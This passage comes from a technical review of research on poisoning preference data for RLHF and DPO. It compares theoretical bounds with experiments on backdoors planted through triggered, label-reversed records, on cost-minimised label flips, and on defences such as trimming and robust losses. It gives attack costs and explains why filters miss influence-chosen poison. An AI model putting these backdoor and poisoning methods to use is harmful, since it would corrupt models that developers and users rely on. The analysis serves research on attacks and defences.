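Distance also works somewhat differently from how the paper describes it, because the reward weights ω grow with Δ too. When the features are shared, their length is βΔ, so without clean data κ is about 1/β² at every distance. With clean data, κ rises with distance but never passes 1/β², so for β of 1 or more the theorem cannot show that DPO is harder to attack. Even with β = λ = 0.1 and 1,000 clean comparisons, κ exceeds 1 only once Δ passes about 2,000. A change of that size could multiply the odds between two answers by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, even if their features differ by only 0.01.

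The paper acknowledges that its lower bound for DPO becomes vacuous when the clean dataset is large. It treats this as a mild restriction because the target policy often differs greatly from the reference policy in practice. But with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 and a distance of Δ = 10 between the two policies, 36 clean comparisons are enough to make the bound vacuous. With 10,000, the distance would have to exceed 167 for the bound to be informative. DPO usually has no such penalty, and the bound is then vacuous at any distance.

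A real difference between the methods can arise when rewards and policies use different features. Nika, Mandal and colleagues, from the same group, had already studied this case for honest data in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024). They proved that RLHF's loss from limited data shrinks like √(d_R/N), where d_R is the number of reward features, and that DPO's shrinks like √(d_P/N) at the best choice of β, where d_P is the number of policy features. RLHF therefore has the advantage when rewards need fewer features than policies. If the true reward is not linear, however, RLHF has an error that more data cannot remove, while lowering β as the data grows shrinks the corresponding error in DPO.

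Simpler rewards could also protect RLHF against some attacks. Suppose the reward model sees only an answer's length, while the policy can also tell superheroes from coins. No set of false comparisons can then teach an RLHF learner to prefer superheroes among answers of equal length, because every reward it can fit treats them alike. A DPO learner has no such protection. The attack paper overlooks this case. It assumes that policy features can express every linear reward, and infers that some linear reward produces any given target policy. The assumption guarantees only the converse, that every linear reward has a matching policy. (The protection has a price, of course. Honest annotators can't teach this learner anything about superheroes either.)

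### How much the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs full knowledge to compute g, because g depends on the clean comparisons, the features and the learner's settings, including λ and β. A competitor who had bribed one annotator would have to guess most of these.

The assumption that an attacker can create whatever pairs it needs is even harder to accept. For a language model, the features would be an embedding, the model's internal list of numbers for a text. Text is discrete, so many such lists may not correspond to any sentence, and Nika and colleagues do not show that a suitable second answer always exists. The simplest optimal attack also repeats a single comparison n times, so a company that deletes duplicate records would reduce it to one.

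These assumptions affect the upper and lower bounds differently. A lower bound that holds for a very powerful attacker also holds for a weaker one, so it can reassure a defender. An upper bound shows only that the powerful attacker could succeed with that many false comparisons. When clean data is present, the paper gives a lower bound only for DPO, and that bound becomes uninformative for large datasets.

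The whole analysis depends on linear rewards and policies of the assumed exponential form ("loglinear" policies). These assumptions turn the fit into a logistic regression with a single minimum, so the attacker can calculate the learner's result in advance. The attacker can't be sure of the result for a neural network whose features change during training, and Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attacks are feasible for general reward and policy models. Their paper contains no experiments. It also considers only learners that treat every record as genuine, and leaves attacks on robust variants to future work.

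## Do these results carry over to language models?

One experiment appears to contradict the theorem about DPO. Nika and colleagues concluded that DPO tends to resist poisoning better than RLHF when the target policy is far from the reference policy. But in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models and concluded that DPO is more vulnerable. They report that an attack on DPO needs to poison only 0.5% of the data, whereas one on RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF's second stage) needs at least 4%.

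Both figures are for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a fixed phrase. Pathmanathan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's data on harmlessness. In the poisoned records they added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the label. They then had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5, and checked the ratings against a reward model trained on clean data. For Llama 2 after five passes through the data, the ratings with the trigger present were:

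| Poisoned share | Records picked at random | Records picked for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% (about 212 records) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

When the poisoned records were chosen at random, DPO needed about as much poison as PPO. The 4% figure for PPO comes from an earlier experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, which Pathmanathan and colleagues did not rerun. Rando and Tramèr also tried choosing records by the gap in reward between the two answers, but this didn't help. The evidence suggests that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to an attacker who can choose records well, but this comparison relies on two separate studies.

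Choosing the most influential records requires knowledge of the model. The most influential 0.5% of records for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with either.

The theorem is about a different attack, so none of this refutes it. The attacker in the theorem adds pairs of its own design and has to reproduce a whole target policy. Distance to that target is averaged over ordinary prompts, which don't contain the trigger, so by this measure a backdoored model can look almost identical to a clean one. The proof also assumes fixed features, but a neural network's features change as it trains.

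The linear model does suggest why an attacker with a trigger needs so few false votes. Suppose one feature is present only when an answer uses superheroes and the prompt contains the trigger. Clean comparisons never vary in that feature, so they don't affect its weight. Against the 1,000 honest votes from earlier, an attacker without a trigger had to add 463 false ones. With the trigger and a penalty of λ = 0.1, a single false vote makes the fitted chance of a vote for the superheroes 78% whenever the trigger is present, and it would do the same against a million honest votes. (None of the papers includes this calculation. Real models have no ready-made feature for a trigger and train for only a few passes, so one record would hardly be enough.) In experiments, attacks without a trigger also needed many false labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, chosen for influence,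 to match the effect of flipping a random 50%.

### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

The broadest test is *PoisonBench* by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), which covers 21 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in eight scenarios. In four, the attacker poisons 3% of the data to try to make the model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration when a trigger is present. In the other four, the attacker poisons 5% to try to make the model's answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the trigger is present. The main experiments all use DPO.

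The trigger's effect varied greatly between models. Averaged over the four mention scenarios, it raised the frequency of the planted word by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. The increase was 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 in the largest, but in Llama 2 it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. In the other scenarios, the attacks damaged helpfulness far more than honesty. The linear theory does little to explain the differences between models, since it takes the features as given and the differences presumably come from what each model learned before preference training.

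Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the planted word's frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For "Tesla" in Llama 3 8B, the fitted line is

log(frequency) = 143.37 × share − 7.41.

Each extra percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplies the frequency by about four. Fu and colleagues infer that even a little poisoned data can change a model's behaviour dramatically. But their line gives a frequency of only 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The line also can't hold at every share, because for "Trump" in the same model it passes a frequency of 100% before the share reaches 2.7%.

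The theory's exponential policies would produce roughly this kind of relation. For a given β, raising an answer's reward by a fixed amount multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. If each extra point of poison raises the fitted reward by about the same amount, the frequency grows exponentially until it nears its ceiling.

Neither experiment shows whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned records or on their number, because both vary the share within datasets of fixed size, so the two rise together. A test would have to add clean data while holding the number of poisoned records constant. The difference is large in practice, because an attack that needed 212 records out of 42,537 would need about 5,000 out of a million if success depends on the share, but still 212 if it depends on the number.

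The linear theory suggests that whether these results carry over to language models depends on the attack. If honest comparisons contradict the attacker, their influence grows with the dataset, so the attacker needs more poisoned comparisons to match it. This isn't necessary when a trigger has its own feature, because no honest comparisons contradict the attack.

### Flipping labels instead of adding comparisons

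The bribed annotator can only reverse labels, a case that Nika and colleagues left open. Two groups have since worked on it.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from the condition that the fitted reward weights ω satisfy,

Σ pₙ xₙ = Σ σ(ω · xₙ) xₙ,

where pₙ is the recorded share of votes for the first answer in pair n, and xₙ is the difference between the two answers' features. The labels appear only on the left, so any two sets of labels with the same left side produce the same reward model. Reversing two votes on pairs that differ by 1 has the same effect as reversing one vote on a pair that differs by 2 in the same direction. When there are more records than features, many sets of labels are equivalent in this way, and the attacker can look for the cheapest.

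The same condition gives a lower bound. Let δ be the list of changes an attack makes to the vote shares, and v the part of δ that affects the fit (its projection onto the row space of the feature differences). Any attack with the same effect must make changes that add up to at least

‖v‖² / max |vₙ|.

This treats vote shares as continuous and gives the attacker exact knowledge of the reward model's form.

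Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. They trained the whole network with DPO, so the features could change. The method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of 160,800. It gave no reduction on a small dataset with fewer training records than features. The attack with fewer flips did not always have the same effect as the original. In Phi-3.5-mini on the largest dataset, it used 30% fewer flips, but answers grew by only 27% instead of 55%.

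Kusaka and colleagues also proved that a richer set of fixed features never reduces the corruption needed to reach a given target reward. This is consistent with the defence theorem, which tolerates less corruption as the number of features grows. Their result concerns reaching one exact target, and every extra feature is one more thing the attacker has to get right. The defence theorem bounds harm in every direction, and extra features add directions.

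Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied label flips against DPO with exponential policies. Flipping a label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by βxₙ, up to sign, whatever the current policy is, where xₙ is the difference between the two answers' features. If g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, the attacker needs flips whose changes add up to −g. Since no two answers' features differ by more than 2, this takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. For the 1,000 votes on coins and superheroes, the gradient at a tie is 231β, so the bound is 116 flips. The attack actually takes 231, because the features of this pair differ by only 1.

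An attacker who only flips labels, unlike one who can invent pairs, can't reach most targets exactly, because N records allow only 2ᴺ combinations of flips. Deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-hard in general, but Yang and colleagues give conditions that rule out every attack with K flips. One condition is that ‖g‖ exceeds √K times the largest singular value of the matrix of possible changes. Their tests on real preference data were small, with at most 401 comparisons, and they built each target by flipping labels in advance, so a solution always existed. The tests show that the algorithms can find such a solution, but not that an attacker could impose a policy of its own choosing.

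### Defences when false labels look plausible

Trimmed maximum likelihood assumes that the fitted model will give false labels low probability. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried a simple filter of this kind on a dataset with 5% poisoned records. When they removed the 10% of records that the model fitted worst, most of the poisoned records remained. Removing the 10% it fitted best caught 60% of the poisoned records chosen for their influence, but few of those chosen at random. This is probably because a network that has learned the trigger can easily predict the false labels.

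The filter was much simpler than the algorithm in the 2024 defence paper, but even that algorithm's guarantee would offer little protection against a backdoor, because it limits the reward lost on ordinary prompts, where a backdoor has no effect.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove records without looking at their labels. Their method, Trim-K, drops the K pairs whose reversal would change the gradient most, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. It doesn't single out honest dissenters, which is an advantage over trimming by likelihood. If sₙ is the n-th largest of these possible changes, the average gradient ends up within

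(K sₖ₊₁ + s₁ + … + sₖ) / N + K sₖ₊₁ / (N − K)

of its clean value, for every choice of K flips, with k = K in the subscripts. With no defence at all, however, K flips can move the average gradient by at most (s₁ + … + sₖ)/N, which is never larger. The method can still help when the dropped pairs resemble the rest, because the first term then overstates what is lost by dropping them. Yang and colleagues themselves note that their theorem doesn't rank defences. It covers only exponential policies, and they describe their tests on small nonlinear ones as preliminary.

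*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for general classes of policies, including nonlinear ones, but against a weaker attacker. It replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the model gives a recorded label a probability of 0.01%, the logarithmic loss is 9.2, but the squared loss can't exceed 1, so no single false label can dominate the fit. The proof assumes that each label is corrupted independently with a fixed probability and that prompts and answers are left intact, so it doesn't cover attackers who choose which labels to flip or who insert triggers. It also requires the learner to find the policy that minimises the loss exactly, which training a neural network does not ensure.

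Protection against random errors may not carry over to deliberate attacks. In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels, on Llama 2 7B. The attack lowered helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 under ordinary DPO. With IPO, another variant, the drop was 22.7 points, but the model's behaviour without the trigger also differed more from a clean model's.

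### Shifted prompts are a different problem

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses a different kind of robustness that is easy to confuse with robustness to corruption. It studies how a model can keep performing well when users' prompts differ from those in the training data, even if none of the labels are corrupted. The learner minimises its loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a distance ρ, where ρ = 0.1 allows a tenth of the total weight to move. In practice, each training step gives more weight to the examples that the model currently fits worst.

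They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which the better answer is known. With ρ = 0.2, average accuracy was 72.9%, against 72.3% for ordinary training, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. With ρ = 0.4, the average dropped to 61.0%. The gains were clearer for DPO, where accuracy on MT Bench, a test whose prompts differ from the training data, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4.

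This method can backfire against false labels, because it emphasises the records that trimming would discard. Take the earlier example of 80 votes for the coins and 20 for the superheroes, where the true weight is 1.39. With ρ = 0.1, the worst reweighting turns 80–20 into 70–30, and the fitted weight falls to 0.85. An ordinary learner makes the same error when an attacker flips ten votes for the coins. If an attacker does flip those ten votes, the robust learner treats the resulting 70–30 as 60–40, and its weight falls to 0.41. It does better when the flips go the other way. Mandal and colleagues list data corruption as a separate problem, but *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses their version of DPO as a baseline in tests with corrupted rankings. The paper's own method, which guards against wrong rankings of a fixed list of answers, improved on ordinary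 training in those tests.

### Which assumptions hold up

The experiments support the theory most strongly on the role of β. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning Llama 2 became more effective as they lowered β, as one would expect if a higher β makes attacks harder by keeping the model closer to the reference policy. Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of label flips an attack needs, which also suggests that calculations with fixed features remain useful for networks whose features change.

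Backdoors also violate the assumptions that an average over ordinary prompts captures the harm and that clean data covers the directions an attacker can exploit. The filtering results are further evidence against the idea that false labels are easy to detect.

Much remains untested, including the assumption that an attacker can write an answer with any features it likes. These experiments also do not run the defence algorithms of Radanovic's group on language models. Nor do they poison DPO and PPO under matched conditions, which a fair test of the comparison theorem would require.
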